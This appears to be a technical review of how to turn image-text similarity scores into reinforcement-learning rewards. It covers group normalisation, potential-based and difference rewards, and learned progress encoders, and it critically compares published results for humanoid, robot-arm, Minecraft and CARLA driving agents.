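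Normalisation can't correct such a ranking either, since the image with the highest raw score always gets the highest advantage. If four attempts ended in the four frames of the humanoid example, the close-up would get an advantage of 1.10 and the kneeling robot 0.73. Luo and colleagues didn't train a version without group normalisation, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

Chen and colleagues also use GRPO, after first rescaling their cosines with (cos + 1)/2. If every drawing in the group is valid, the rescaling cancels out. But the added constant matters when some code fails to produce a drawing, because failures get a reward of 0. Suppose three drawings have cosines of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and a fourth attempt fails. With raw cosines, the advantages of the three drawings run from 0.19 to 0.93. With rescaled cosines, they run from 0.54 to 0.62, because the gap between valid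 and failed attempts accounts for most of the standard deviation. With rescaling, the model therefore learns to write working code first, and gets almost no signal about which drawing fits the caption best until failures become rare.

### Dividing by a very small spread

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same spread of advantages, even if its scores barely differ. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two groups of CLIP scores: 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 in one, and 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 in the other. Both become −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342 after normalisation. The differences of 0.001 are probably noise, yet they affect the generator's training as much as differences ten times larger.

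Luo and colleagues met this problem during training, when rewards dropped for a time and the final result stopped improving. They now generate a new group whenever the standard deviation of its scores falls below the 10th percentile of earlier groups. The GenEval score reached 0.73 with this filter and 0.60 without it. This difference is surprisingly large for a filter that should replace about one group in ten, and the paper gives only one result per version. Other settings mattered as much. For example, a penalty for straying from the original generator held the score to 0.62.

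Sun and colleagues keep the narrow groups but reduce their influence. Their method, SLAS, makes three changes. It drops the division by each prompt's standard deviation, leaving the difference $\Delta$ between a score and the group's average. It then raises the size of this difference to a power above 1, keeping its sign:

$$A = \text{sign}(\Delta)\,|\Delta|^{1+\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect, not the discount factor. Finally, the method divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, because otherwise the size of each update would depend on the scale of the reward. In the example, the best image has a difference of 0.015 in the wide group and 0.0015 in the narrow group. GRPO gives the two images equal weight because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Without that division, the first image counts 10 times as much as the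 second, and with $\gamma = 1$ it counts 100 times as much.

The researchers compared SLAS with DanceGRPO, an existing method that divides by each prompt's standard deviation. Both used a mix of scores from CLIP and HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences. UniGenBench++, the second benchmark in the table, uses a language model as the judge.

| Generator and test | Before training | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
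|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.2 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

FLUX.1 Dev, the stronger generator, did worse on every test after training with DanceGRPO than before. Its images had exaggerated contrast and were too stylised, which Sun and colleagues attribute to optimising for tiny differences in score. SLAS avoided most of the loss but brought little improvement over the original generator. With SLAS, the generator's counting score on GenEval fell from 0.74 to 0.64. It also did worse on long prompts, which the researchers suspect is because the prompts in the training data were short.

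The comparison changes the divisor and adds the power at the same time, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from dropping the per-prompt standard deviation. Dividing by that standard deviation isn't always harmful, since Mask-GRPO does it and improved its generator a lot. The division may also be useful because some prompts may produce a narrow range of scores even when their images differ in quality, and the generator would learn little from them without it. Filtering out groups with a narrow range of scores has the same drawback.

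### Repeating the same start

An image generator can easily make six attempts at one prompt. Each starts from a blank canvas or fresh random noise, and the prompt defines the whole task, so differences between the scores come from what the generator did and from scoring errors.

Episodes with the same prompt often start differently, with objects in new places, different lighting or the robot in another pose. Suppose one robot kneels in a dim room and ends with a score of 0.250, while another crouches in a bright room and ends with 0.255. Normalising scores within a group containing both would favour crouching, even if the lighting caused the difference.

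In a simulator, the program can save a starting state and run several episodes from it. Comparing these episodes with each other cancels the effect of the lamp without comparing frames within an episode. But with groups of six, the agent sees only a sixth as many different starting states for the same number of episodes. On a real robot, somebody has to put every object back after each attempt, and small differences will remain.

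The designer also has to reduce each episode to one score, such as the last frame's cosine, the average over all frames or *RoboCLIP*'s video similarity. If every action in the episode gets the same advantage, as every step does in Mask-GRPO, a robot that stumbles for 50 steps before kneeling is rewarded for the stumbling too. These errors average out over many episodes, but training needs far more episodes than it would with a reward for each frame.

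## Should the agent be rewarded for the change in score between frames?

Normalising within a group compares whole attempts, so the agent gets only one reward per episode. A difference reward gives feedback at every step, usually by subtracting the previous frame's score from the current one. If a robot takes 20 steps to kneel and its score climbs steadily from 0.240 to 0.270, each step earns 0.0015, while standing still earns nothing. As with subtracting the first frame's score, a lamp that is off for the whole episode doesn't affect the reward.

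What the agent learns from these differences depends on whether it also receives a reward for the task and whether the program discounts the later score.

### Adding differences to a task reward

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a program can add a certain kind of difference to any task reward without changing the best policy. Let the potential $\Phi$ be any function of the state, such as an image-text score. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task reward plus the bonus

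$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

All the potentials in between cancel, so the sum is called telescoping. For example, $\Phi(s_1)$ enters the first bonus as $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the second bonus, discounted by $\gamma$, contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. If the episode never ends, $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form changes the best policy in some tasks.

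The guarantee holds however bad the potential is. Suppose the simulator can detect kneeling, gives a reward of 1 for it and then ends the episode. If the program adds the raw cosine to this reward, a robot that stands next to the camera forever collects 0.275 / 0.05 = 5.5 at a discount factor of 0.95, while one that kneels at once gets 1.27, so the robot would learn never to kneel. If the program adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ instead, kneeling at once returns 1 − 0.240 = 0.76 and standing next to the camera forever returns −0.240. The score still ranks the close-up highest, but this no longer affects which policy is best.

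The 0.76 is correct only if the potential of the final state is zero. Otherwise the return also includes $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which depends on how the episode ended. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first earns a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a state with a potential of 0, the agent gets $1000\gamma$ for reaching the first and $100+10\gamma$ for the second, so it prefers the first, despite its lower task reward, whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

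Leaving out the last bonus doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then ends in $\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})$, which also depends on what the agent did. Grześ instead sets the final potential to zero, which makes the last bonus $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$. He does the same when a time limit ends the episode. A state that is final in one episode can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in another.

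Forgetting this rule would do little harm with raw cosines and a task reward of 1, since the scores of two final frames differ by only a few hundredths. If the cosines were multiplied by 100, the scores would differ by several units, which could outweigh the task reward.

### Choosing a potential that speeds up learning

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged is useful only if it helps the agent find that policy sooner. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, shows that the bonus would help most if the potential $\Phi(s)$ were equal to $V(s)$, the best expected return from state $s$ under the task reward. Adding the bonus changes the best expected return to $V(s)-\Phi(s)$, which would then be zero everywhere, so the agent could choose the best action by looking one step ahead.

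A raw cosine changes much less than this ideal. In the kneeling task, the value of a state rises from $0.95^{19}$, or 0.38, at 20 steps from success to 1 at one step away. The cosine rises by about 0.030 over the same stretch, so the designer would have to multiply it by about 20 to match. Unlike in earlier sections, scaling up the score doesn't risk favouring the close-up, provided the final potential is zero.

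The cosine's constant part also pushes the rewards below zero. With the raw score as the potential, a robot that stands still gets 0.95 × 0.240 − 0.240 = −0.012 at every step. A step towards kneeling gets −0.011, and holding the kneeling pose would get −0.0135, which is worse than standing still. The gains and losses balance over a whole episode, but early in training everything the agent does gets a negative reward. Subtracting 0.240 from the potential changes the rewards for standing still, stepping towards kneeling and holding the pose to 0, +0.0014 and −0.0015.

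*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based rewards with direct rewards for the same quantities on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. The potential-based form sped up learning only marginally, but it was much less sensitive to the scale of the reward terms. The potentials were computed from the simulator's state, so they had none of the noise of an image-text score.

### When differences are the only reward

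Without a task reward, the discounted form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ teaches nothing in an endless episode, because every policy gets the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

The plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ does teach something. Its discounted return is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\big) = -\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The last sum is the return from the raw score. The plain difference therefore has the same best policy as the raw score, including any mistakes. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, a paper on training image encoders for robots, reach the same result by splitting the difference in two:

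$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')+\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big)$$

The first part is the raw score scaled down, and the second is a bonus of a kind that Ng and colleagues proved does not change which policies are optimal.

The table gives the returns for a robot that starts out standing, moves to the given frame in one step and stays there forever, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Frame | Raw score | Discounted difference | Plain difference |
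|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 4.80 | −0.240 | 0 |
| Crouching | 5.10 | −0.240 | 0.015 |
| Kneeling | 5.40 | −0.240 | 0.030 |
| Standing, closer to the camera | 5.50 | −0.240 | 0.035 |

Rewarding the plain difference in score still favors the close-up, because taking differences removes only what stays constant during an episode, and the robot's distance from the camera changes as it walks. To remove that advantage, the program has to subtract the baseline prompt's cosine before it takes the difference.

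The gap between kneeling and standing is also multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which shrinks it from 0.60 to 0.030. If the agent is also rewarded for random behaviour at a fixed rate, its incentive to kneel becomes 20 times weaker relative to that reward. Multiplying the score changes between frames by $1/(1-\gamma)$ restores the incentive.

Rewarding the change in score has an advantage when the agent can end the episode. A constant added to every score cancels out in each difference, so it gives the agent no reason to prolong the episode or end it early.

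In an episode of $T$ steps, the final frame gets extra weight:

$$-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)+\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)$$

The weights on the scores after $\Phi(s_0)$ add up to 1. In a 100-step episode, the final frame has 0.6% of the total weight with a discount factor of 0.95 and 37% with a factor of 0.99. Without discounting, it has all the weight, and the return is $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. A robot trained to kneel could then stand for 99 steps, kneel on the last, and get the same return as if it had knelt throughout. Rewarding only the end result is acceptable for opening a drawer, but not for holding a pose.

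Grześ's rule of setting the final potential to zero applies only when there is a task reward whose optimal policy should be preserved. If score differences are the only reward and there is no discounting, setting the final score to zero gives every policy the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

### Small steps and noise

The change in score between neighbouring frames is small compared with its noise. Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. The raw score of a kneeling frame is 0.030 higher than that of a standing one, which is six times the noise. A single step towards kneeling raises the score by only 0.0015. If the noise in neighbouring frames is independent, the difference between their scores has twice the noise variance of a single score, so its standard deviation is 0.0071, almost five times the gain from the step.

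The errors in neighbouring frames are usually similar, though. If the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one score's noise. Above a correlation of 0.5, the difference is less noisy than the score itself. With $\rho = 0.9$ the noise falls to 0.0022, which is still larger than the signal.

Much of the noise cancels over a whole episode, because an error in one frame's score that raises one difference lowers the next by the same amount. Summed over 20 steps without discounting, the reward contains the total gain of 0.030 and only the errors from the first and last frames. An algorithm that learns from rewards summed over many steps benefits from this cancellation, while one that learns from single steps has to average over many of them.

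The program can also compare each frame with one from further back. Over 20 steps, the gain is the full 0.030 and the independent noise is still 0.0071. If there is no discounting and rewards start after 20 steps, the total is the sum of the last 20 scores minus the sum of the first 20, so the robot has to hold the pose for a while at the end. But the reward depends on a frame that the agent no longer sees, unless the program shows it past frames. ZeST compares each frame with the episode's first, the earliest one available, and so rewards the agent for staying at a high score, as the raw cosine does.

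### Paying only for increases

Using $\max(0, \Phi(s')-\Phi(s))$ as the reward, as a designer might to reward progress without punishing setbacks, breaks the cancellation. The agent keeps its reward for an increase in score even if the score later falls.

Suppose the robot takes two steps to crouch and two to stand up again. In 100 steps it can crouch 25 times, earning 0.015 each time, for an undiscounted total of 0.375. Kneeling down and staying there earns 0.030. Klassen quotes a well-known 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

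Under this rule, a robot that does nothing can earn a reward from noise alone. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005, the positive part of the difference averages about 0.0028 per step. Over 100 steps that comes to 0.28, nine times the real gain from kneeling.

A safer rule rewards the agent only for the amount by which the score exceeds its previous best in the episode. The undiscounted total is then the highest score minus the first, however often the robot goes up and down. In the noisy example, a motionless robot would receive only about 0.013. Fan and colleagues used this rule in the hand-written rewards for their Minecraft tasks, rewarding the agent each time it got closer to a cow than it had been before in that episode. In the hunting task, they reset the closest distance after every hit, because the cow runs away and the agent has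 to chase it again.

This rule has a weakness with image-text scores because a single frame scored too high sets a record that the agent keeps. The agent also can't tell what the record is from the current frame alone.

### Changes in probability in Minecraft

Fan and colleagues also tried a difference reward on MineCLIP's output, rewarding the agent for the change in the goal prompt's softmax probability from one step to the next. They did this because agents rewarded with the probability itself could end up staring at an object, such as a portal, without moving closer.

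The theory suggests two explanations for why the agent stares at the object. If reaching the object ends the episode, the agent earns more by watching it from a distance, and a difference reward removes that incentive. The softmax may also saturate as soon as the object comes into view, and a difference reward can't recover the lost information.

The published comparison covers only the tasks with animals.

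| Task | Plain probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Hunt a cow | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shear a sheep | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The difference reward and the plain probability both did badly compared with the direct reward, which subtracts the chance level and sets negative values to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the direct reward suits moving creatures and the difference reward suits static objects. But the difference reward uses the probability without the cut-off at zero, so it is fairer to compare it with the plain probability, and those two did about equally well. These results don't show that difference rewards are unsuitable for moving animals.

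The plain probability may have failed because its positive constant encouraged agents to leave the animals alive and prolong the episode. Rewarding the change in score cancels that constant, yet the agents did no better, so either the constant wasn't the main problem or the differences introduced another. The differences may have been too small to learn from, because two consecutive inputs to MineCLIP share 15 of their 16 frames.

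Fan and colleagues used only the difference reward for four tasks that had no test of success in the simulator. The success rates were 37.4% for finding a portal, 33.4% for finding an ocean, 91.6% for digging a hole and 97.6% for laying carpet. They used MineCLIP both to compute the reward and to judge whether the agents had succeeded.

### Training an encoder so that differences track progress

CLIP's training doesn't require the score to rise steadily as someone carries out a task. VIP (Value-Implicit Pre-training) trains an image encoder to make the score rise this way, using ordinary videos of people doing things. Its score $S(o,g)$ is the negative of the distance between the embeddings of a frame $o$ and a goal image $g$.

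The training imagines an agent that pays 1 for every step until it reaches the last frame of the video. For a frame $k$ steps before the end, the discounted cost is

$$1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

If the score were minus this cost, each step towards the goal would raise it by $\gamma^{k-1}$, a positive amount that reaches 1 on the last step. The difference reward would then be positive all the way. To push the score in this direction, training minimises

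$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-S(o_0,g)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(S(o,g)+1-\gamma S(o',g)\big)\big]$$

where $o_0$ is the first frame of a clip, and $o$ and $o'$ are neighbouring frames. The first term pulls the start of the clip towards the goal. The second grows when a frame scores too high compared with the one after it, so it spreads the frames out in order. This version of the formula comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, a follow-up paper. *VIP* itself prints the loss with the signs of the two distances in the second term reversed, which would push later frames away from the goal, so anyone implementing the method should start from the later version.

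Ma, Sodhani and colleagues tested the VIP encoder in a simulated kitchen, on 12 tasks seen from three cameras. A planning program tried many sequences of actions in the simulator and favoured those with the highest difference reward. With VIP, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks, and up to 44% when it could try more sequences. With other encoders, more search often made the results worse, because the planner found movements that scored highly without advancing the task. Agents that learned by trial and error with VIP's reward succeeded 40% of the time, while agents rewarded only for success solved none of the tasks.

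On a real robot, the researchers used the reward to decide which steps of about 20 demonstrations the robot should imitate most closely. Compared with imitating every step equally, this raised the success rate from 20% to 90% for folding a towel and from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon, over ten attempts at each task.

These tests used the difference reward with every encoder, so the results support VIP's training but don't show whether rewarding differences helps. The training may matter for a difference reward because, on videos of successful attempts, VIP's distance to the goal rose at far fewer steps than the other encoders' did. At each step where the distance rises in such a video, a difference reward punishes correct behaviour.

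LIV (Language-Image Value learning) extends VIP to goals given in words and shows that CLIP's loss is a special case of VIP's. If every video is one repeated picture that matches its caption, $o$ and $o'$ are the same and the exponent becomes $(1-\gamma)S+1$. The loss is then a contrastive loss, which contains no information about the order of events.

LIV starts from CLIP's weights and trains on 90,000 clips of people working in kitchens. Its final loss adds VIP's loss for goal images to a contrastive loss between each clip's last frame and its caption. Training therefore links the caption to progress only indirectly, by tying the caption to the last frame and the last frame to the frames before it. During training, LIV divides the cosine by $1-\gamma$, the same factor that compensates for the small scale of plain score differences.

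The LIV paper reports that LIV gives useful rewards for videos of robots it has never seen, and that it beats earlier language-based reward models when a planner uses it to choose actions. Independent results are less encouraging. LIV was one of the models whose score kept fluctuating on the successful button-pressing run that Zhou and colleagues plotted.

Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) compared the training losses under equal conditions in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*. They tuned the same encoder, SigLIP2, on the same 132 expert runs of simulated robot-arm tasks, then tested it on three held-out tasks. One test was to pick which of two frames had the higher ground-truth reward. The other measured, from −1 to 1, how well the order of the scores matched the order of the frames in expert runs.

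| Training loss | Picks the better frame | Match with the order of expert frames |
|---|---|---|
| None (SigLIP2 as released) | 46.9% | −0.18 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 0.34 |
| VIP with a sentence as the goal | 58.1% | 0.32 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 0.61 |
| Triplet | 68.9% | 0.63 |

The triplet loss is the simplest of these. It takes two frames from the same run and requires the later one to match the instruction with a higher score by a fixed margin, so it trains the difference directly. Untuned SigLIP2 ordered frames slightly backwards on average, so rewarding the change in score would have punished the expert more often than not.

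Roy and colleagues don't show that LIV's published model is bad. Their version of its loss has a term that the final LIV loss omits, training was unstable until they lowered the learning rate, and 132 runs are very few compared with 90,000 clips. They also didn't train any agents. Picking the better of two frames from different moments is easier than ranking neighbouring frames, which a difference reward requires at every step. None of the losses worked well on opening a door.

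### Testing Reward-Zero

*Reward-Zero* keeps CLIP as it is and changes the potential. With $s_0$ as the embedding of the episode's first frame, it uses

$$\Phi = 0.7\,(s\cdot g)-0.3\,(s\cdot s_0)$$

The second term penalises frames that look like the start of the episode. The researchers checked this potential on six successful episodes of simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. They compared consecutive frames taken at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion, for a total of 18 steps. The potential rose by more than 0.001 on 13 of them. The score from a slower method, in which one model describes the picture and another compares the description with the goal, did so on 12. The potential rose between the first and last frames of all six episodes, but it rose at every step in only two.

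A lead of one step out of 18 is no evidence that CLIP is better, and guessing would get about nine right. The test also favours the penalty, because the first frame has a cosine of exactly 1 with itself and any change in the picture lowers the penalty. If the second frame has a cosine of 0.95 with the first, the potential gains 0.015 from the penalty alone. It could therefore get the first step of each episode and the jump from start to finish right without any text. If it got all six first steps right that way, it got only seven of the other twelve right. The paper has no results for CLIP without the penalty, or for the penalty without the goal prompt, so we don't know how much the text contributes.

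The penalty makes the close-up problem worse for the humanoid. In the table below, the cosines with the first frame are invented, and the last row adds a robot that has fallen over.

| Frame | Cosine to goal prompt | Cosine to first frame | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (first frame) | 0.240 | 1.00 | −0.132 |
| Crouching | 0.255 | 0.95 | −0.107 |
| Kneeling | 0.270 | 0.90 | −0.081 |
| Standing, closer to the camera | 0.275 | 0.85 | −0.063 |
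| Lying on the floor | 0.240 | 0.80 | −0.072 |

Falling over now scores higher than kneeling because it changes the picture more. More than half of the gain from kneeling also comes from the penalty rather than the goal prompt.

The agent's reward is more complicated than a difference:

$$R = r_{\text{base}}+\beta\,\frac{1+\max(0,\,\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})}{1+\exp\big(-10\,(\Phi_t-0.7)\big)}$$

The paper allows $r_{\text{base}}$ to be either the potential or its change since the last step, but doesn't make clear which the agents received. The fraction is meant to add a bonus near completion, when the potential approaches 0.7. But a potential of 0.7 would require, for example, a cosine of 1 with the goal prompt and 0 with the first frame. At the kneeling frame's potential of −0.081, the fraction is about 0.0004, so with the recommended $\beta$ of 0.5 the bonus is 0.0002 per step. A threshold of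 0.7 makes more sense for the paper's other potential, which compares two texts, because cosines between texts can be much higher.

The clipped increase has the same flaw that made the cyclist ride in circles, but it can do little harm here because it only multiplies a bonus that is already close to zero. If a designer lowered the threshold to a level the potential reaches, the bonus would mostly reward the agent for staying at a high score.

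*Reward-Zero* then adds this reward to hand-made rewards and trains agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. On a task where a four-legged robot walks to a target, agents with the extra reward succeeded more often over two million steps and trained more steadily than agents with the hand-made reward alone. This shows at most that the extra reward can help an agent that already has a good one. The combined reward doesn't have the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe, so it could change the best policy in another task.

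The cause of the improvement is also hard to identify. The researchers varied $\beta$ and found that 0.1 worked better than 0.05 or 0.2. If the bonus were as small as the published threshold implies, $\beta$ should have made almost no difference. Either the experiments used settings other than the published ones, or the curves differ because of ordinary variation between training runs. In another test, the researchers describe calling the reward every 25 steps as the default, although they present CLIP's speed as what makes a reward at every step possible. Training an agent on the plain change in the goal prompt's cosine, with the same hand-made reward, would show whether the penalty and the bonus add anything.

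## Which transformation does best when they are compared?

Most experiments so far compare one transformation with the raw score or a variant of itself. Three papers on simulated driving report results for several transformations side by side. In their tables, subtracting one prompt's cosine from another's does far better than thresholding, projection and the raw cosine. But the agents trained on that difference were also rewarded for their speed and position on the road, and the agents that failed were not.

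### Six rewards on the same streets

In *VLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained agents to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a map with 20 other vehicles. Each agent received a view of the road from above, its own speed and controls, and the next 15 points on its route. An episode ended if the car hit something, strayed more than 3 metres from the centre line, or stayed below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds. They trained each agent for a million steps three times, with different random seeds.

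They compared their own reward, also called VLM-RL, with five other image-text rewards.

| Reward | Image-text part | Speed or position part |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP | Cosine of each frame with the goal prompt | None |
| VLM-SR | 1 if the softmax reward exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0 | None |
| VLM-RM | Projection onto the direction from "a car" to "a car is driving safely" | None |
| LORD | 1 minus the cosine with a negative prompt | None |
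| LORD-Speed | Same as LORD | Speed |
| VLM-RL | Half the cosine with a positive prompt minus half the cosine with a negative one | Speed, lane position, heading and stability |

VLM-SR uses the thresholded softmax from Baumli and colleagues, and VLM-RM uses the goal-baseline projection from Rocamonde and colleagues. RoboCLIP originally gave each video a single score, but in this comparison it scores individual frames, so its reward is the raw cosine similarity. LORD, a driving method by Ye and colleagues, had previously worked in a simpler simulator where the agent chose from a few fixed actions.

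VLM-RL doesn't use the difference between the cosines directly as the reward. Its positive prompt is "the road is clear with no car accidents" and its negative prompt is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The program clips half the difference to between −0.03 and 0, then rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The result, $c$, sets a target speed, and the reward is

$$r = \left(1-\frac{|v-c\,v_{\max}|}{v_{\max}}\right) f_{\text{centre}}\; f_{\text{angle}}\; f_{\text{stability}}$$

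Here $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{\max}$ the top speed. The other three factors lie between 0 and 1 and fall if the car leaves the middle of its lane, points the wrong way or swerves. The target speed is therefore the top speed on a clear road and zero when the scene looks like a crash. The agent also gets a reward for completing the task.

The table gives the results on ten test routes, including two versions of VLM-RL that use only one of the prompts.

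| Reward | Speed (km/h) | Route completed | Collision speed (km/h) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP (raw cosine) | 0.44 | 7% | 1.05 | 0% |
| VLM-SR | 0.53 | 2% | 0.18 | 0% |
| VLM-RM | 0.20 | 2% | 0.003 | 0% |
| LORD | 0.17 | 2% | 0.02 | 0% |
| LORD-Speed | 18.9 | 87% | 2.80 | 67% |
| VLM-RL, positive prompt only | 19.4 | 89% | 1.47 | 75% |
| VLM-RL, negative prompt only | 19.2 | 90% | 0.94 | 77% |
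| VLM-RL | 19.3 | 97% | 0.02 | 93% |

### Why four of the cars stayed parked

The four agents without a speed term hardly moved, which also meant they had fewer collisions. During training, LORD's car collided in 9.5% of episodes and VLM-RM's in 16%, compared with 68% for VLM-RL, so a ranking by collision rate alone would favour agents that hardly drive.

Much of this failure comes from scoring a single frame. A car parked on an empty street and a car driving along it look the same in a still picture, so they get the same cosines with any set of prompts, and no transformation of those cosines can reward the car for moving. The humanoid task didn't have this problem because its goals were poses, which a still picture can show.

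The constant part of the score may have made things worse. Crashing ends the episode, so a reward that is positive at every step encourages the car to avoid crashing, and it can avoid most crashes by standing still. With a cosine of 0.2, LORD gives a reward of 0.8 per step whether the car moves or not. The rule against standing still limits this, but only after 90 seconds.

Adding a speed reward to LORD raised its success rate from 0% to 67%. The later *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) combined a difference between two cosines with speed and position terms much like VLM-RL's, and succeeded 97% of the time. Removing the speed and position terms lowered the success rate to 0%, with the car averaging 0.58 km/h, while removing the difference between cosines lowered it only to 67%.

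The raw cosine, the thresholded softmax, the projection and LORD all scored zero, so we can conclude that none of these rewards was enough for this task, but not which of them is best. A fair comparison would put each of them in VLM-RL's formula in place of $c$, with the same prompts and encoder.

### One prompt or two

The single-prompt versions of VLM-RL come closest to that comparison because they change only the prompts, keeping the same encoder and driving terms. Using both prompts raised the success rate from about 76% to 93%. In training, the agent with both prompts completed 4.4 routes per episode, compared with about 3 for either single prompt, and went about twice as long between collisions. With three seeds and standard deviations of 4 to 9 percentage points, this is reasonable evidence that the second prompt helps.

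The clipping limits of −0.03 and 0 suit a difference between cosines, which is close to zero. A single positive cosine of about 0.2 is above both limits, so it would always become 1 and set the target speed to its maximum. If the negative-only version used LORD's formula, its score would always become 1 too. Both agents would then have learned from a constant target speed, which might explain why their results were so similar. The experiment compares two prompts with one if the researchers set new limits for each version, but with no image-text information if they kept the old limits.

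Clipping also complicates comparing encoders. Huang and colleagues plotted the difference during a side collision for CLIP models of four sizes. It fell to −0.14 with the largest model but stayed near −0.02 with the smallest. After clipping and rescaling, −0.14 becomes 0 and −0.02 becomes 0.33, so with the smallest model the target speed would be a third of top speed even during the crash. Agents trained with that model did drive much more slowly. The car trained with the second-largest model averaged about 2 km/h, and the one trained with the second-smallest was the fastest and crashed most. If all four models used the same limits, some of these differences in driving could come from the level of each model's scores rather than from how well it recognised danger.

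Score levels matter more in VLM-RL than in the humanoid task because VLM-RL uses the score to set a target speed, so adding a constant to the score changes how fast the agent should drive. When the score itself is the reward and all episodes have the same length, adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

The researchers also plotted the cosines for three kinds of failure. As the car approached a rear-end collision, the positive cosine fell and the negative one rose, as intended. In a side collision, the positive cosine barely changed, but the negative one rose sharply, so the difference still fell. When the car left the road, both cosines fell and the difference stayed nearly flat. Neither prompt mentions leaving the road, and the subtraction cancelled the drop in the positive cosine, just as it would cancel the effect of a change in lighting.

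This last case also contradicts a claim in *DriveVLM-RL*, a later paper from the same group, that two prompts always distinguish frames better than one. The proof is that two frames with the same positive cosine can have different negative cosines. But two frames with different positive cosines can also have the same difference between positive and negative cosines, in which case the positive prompt alone separates them and the pair doesn't.

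### What the later tables add

*DriveMind*'s results for the same rival methods don't come from a second experiment. Apart from rounding and one standard deviation (for LORD-Speed's route completion), all the averages and standard deviations for these methods match those in *VLM-RL*. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce them, especially since the agents in the two papers receive different inputs.

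The formulas also differ. Wasif and colleagues write VLM-SR as a softmax probability without a threshold, and VLM-RM as a plain dot product:

$$(s-b)\cdot(g-b) = (s\cdot g-s\cdot b)+(1-g\cdot b)$$

This is the difference between the two cosines plus a constant. It ranks the four humanoid frames in the same order as full projection, but its values are around 0.15 instead of 0.96, and it leaves out the adjustable projection strength that Rocamonde and colleagues considered important. For LORD, they write minus the cosine instead of one minus the cosine, which turns a reward of 0.8 per step into −0.2. When a crash ends the episode, the positive reward encourages the car to keep the episode going, while the negative reward encourages it to crash early.

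The only new result in the table is therefore DriveMind's success rate of 97% (standard deviation 6 points), compared with 93% (4 points) for VLM-RL. That difference is too small to mean much. DriveMind also adds prompts that a small vision-language model rewrites when the scene changes, so even a larger difference wouldn't have shown which transformation is better.

*DriveVLM-RL* retrained the rival methods from scratch. It made the traffic harder by adding 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the 20 vehicles. Its method keeps VLM-RL's pair of prompts and adds a second score for frames with people, bicycles, motorcycles or animals in view. For this score, a vision-language model describes the danger in words, and CLIP compares the front-camera image with that description. Chen-SAC, in the last row, is a hand-written reward with no image-text score.

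| Reward | Speed (km/h) | Route completed | Collisions per episode | Collision speed (km/h) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP (raw cosine) | 0.13 | 2% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0% |
| VLM-SR | 0.06 | 1% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0% |
| VLM-RM | 0.08 | 2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| LORD | 0.36 | 3% | 0.07 | 1.52 | 0% |
| VLM-RL | 14.4 | 51% | 0.10 | 10.09 | 40% |
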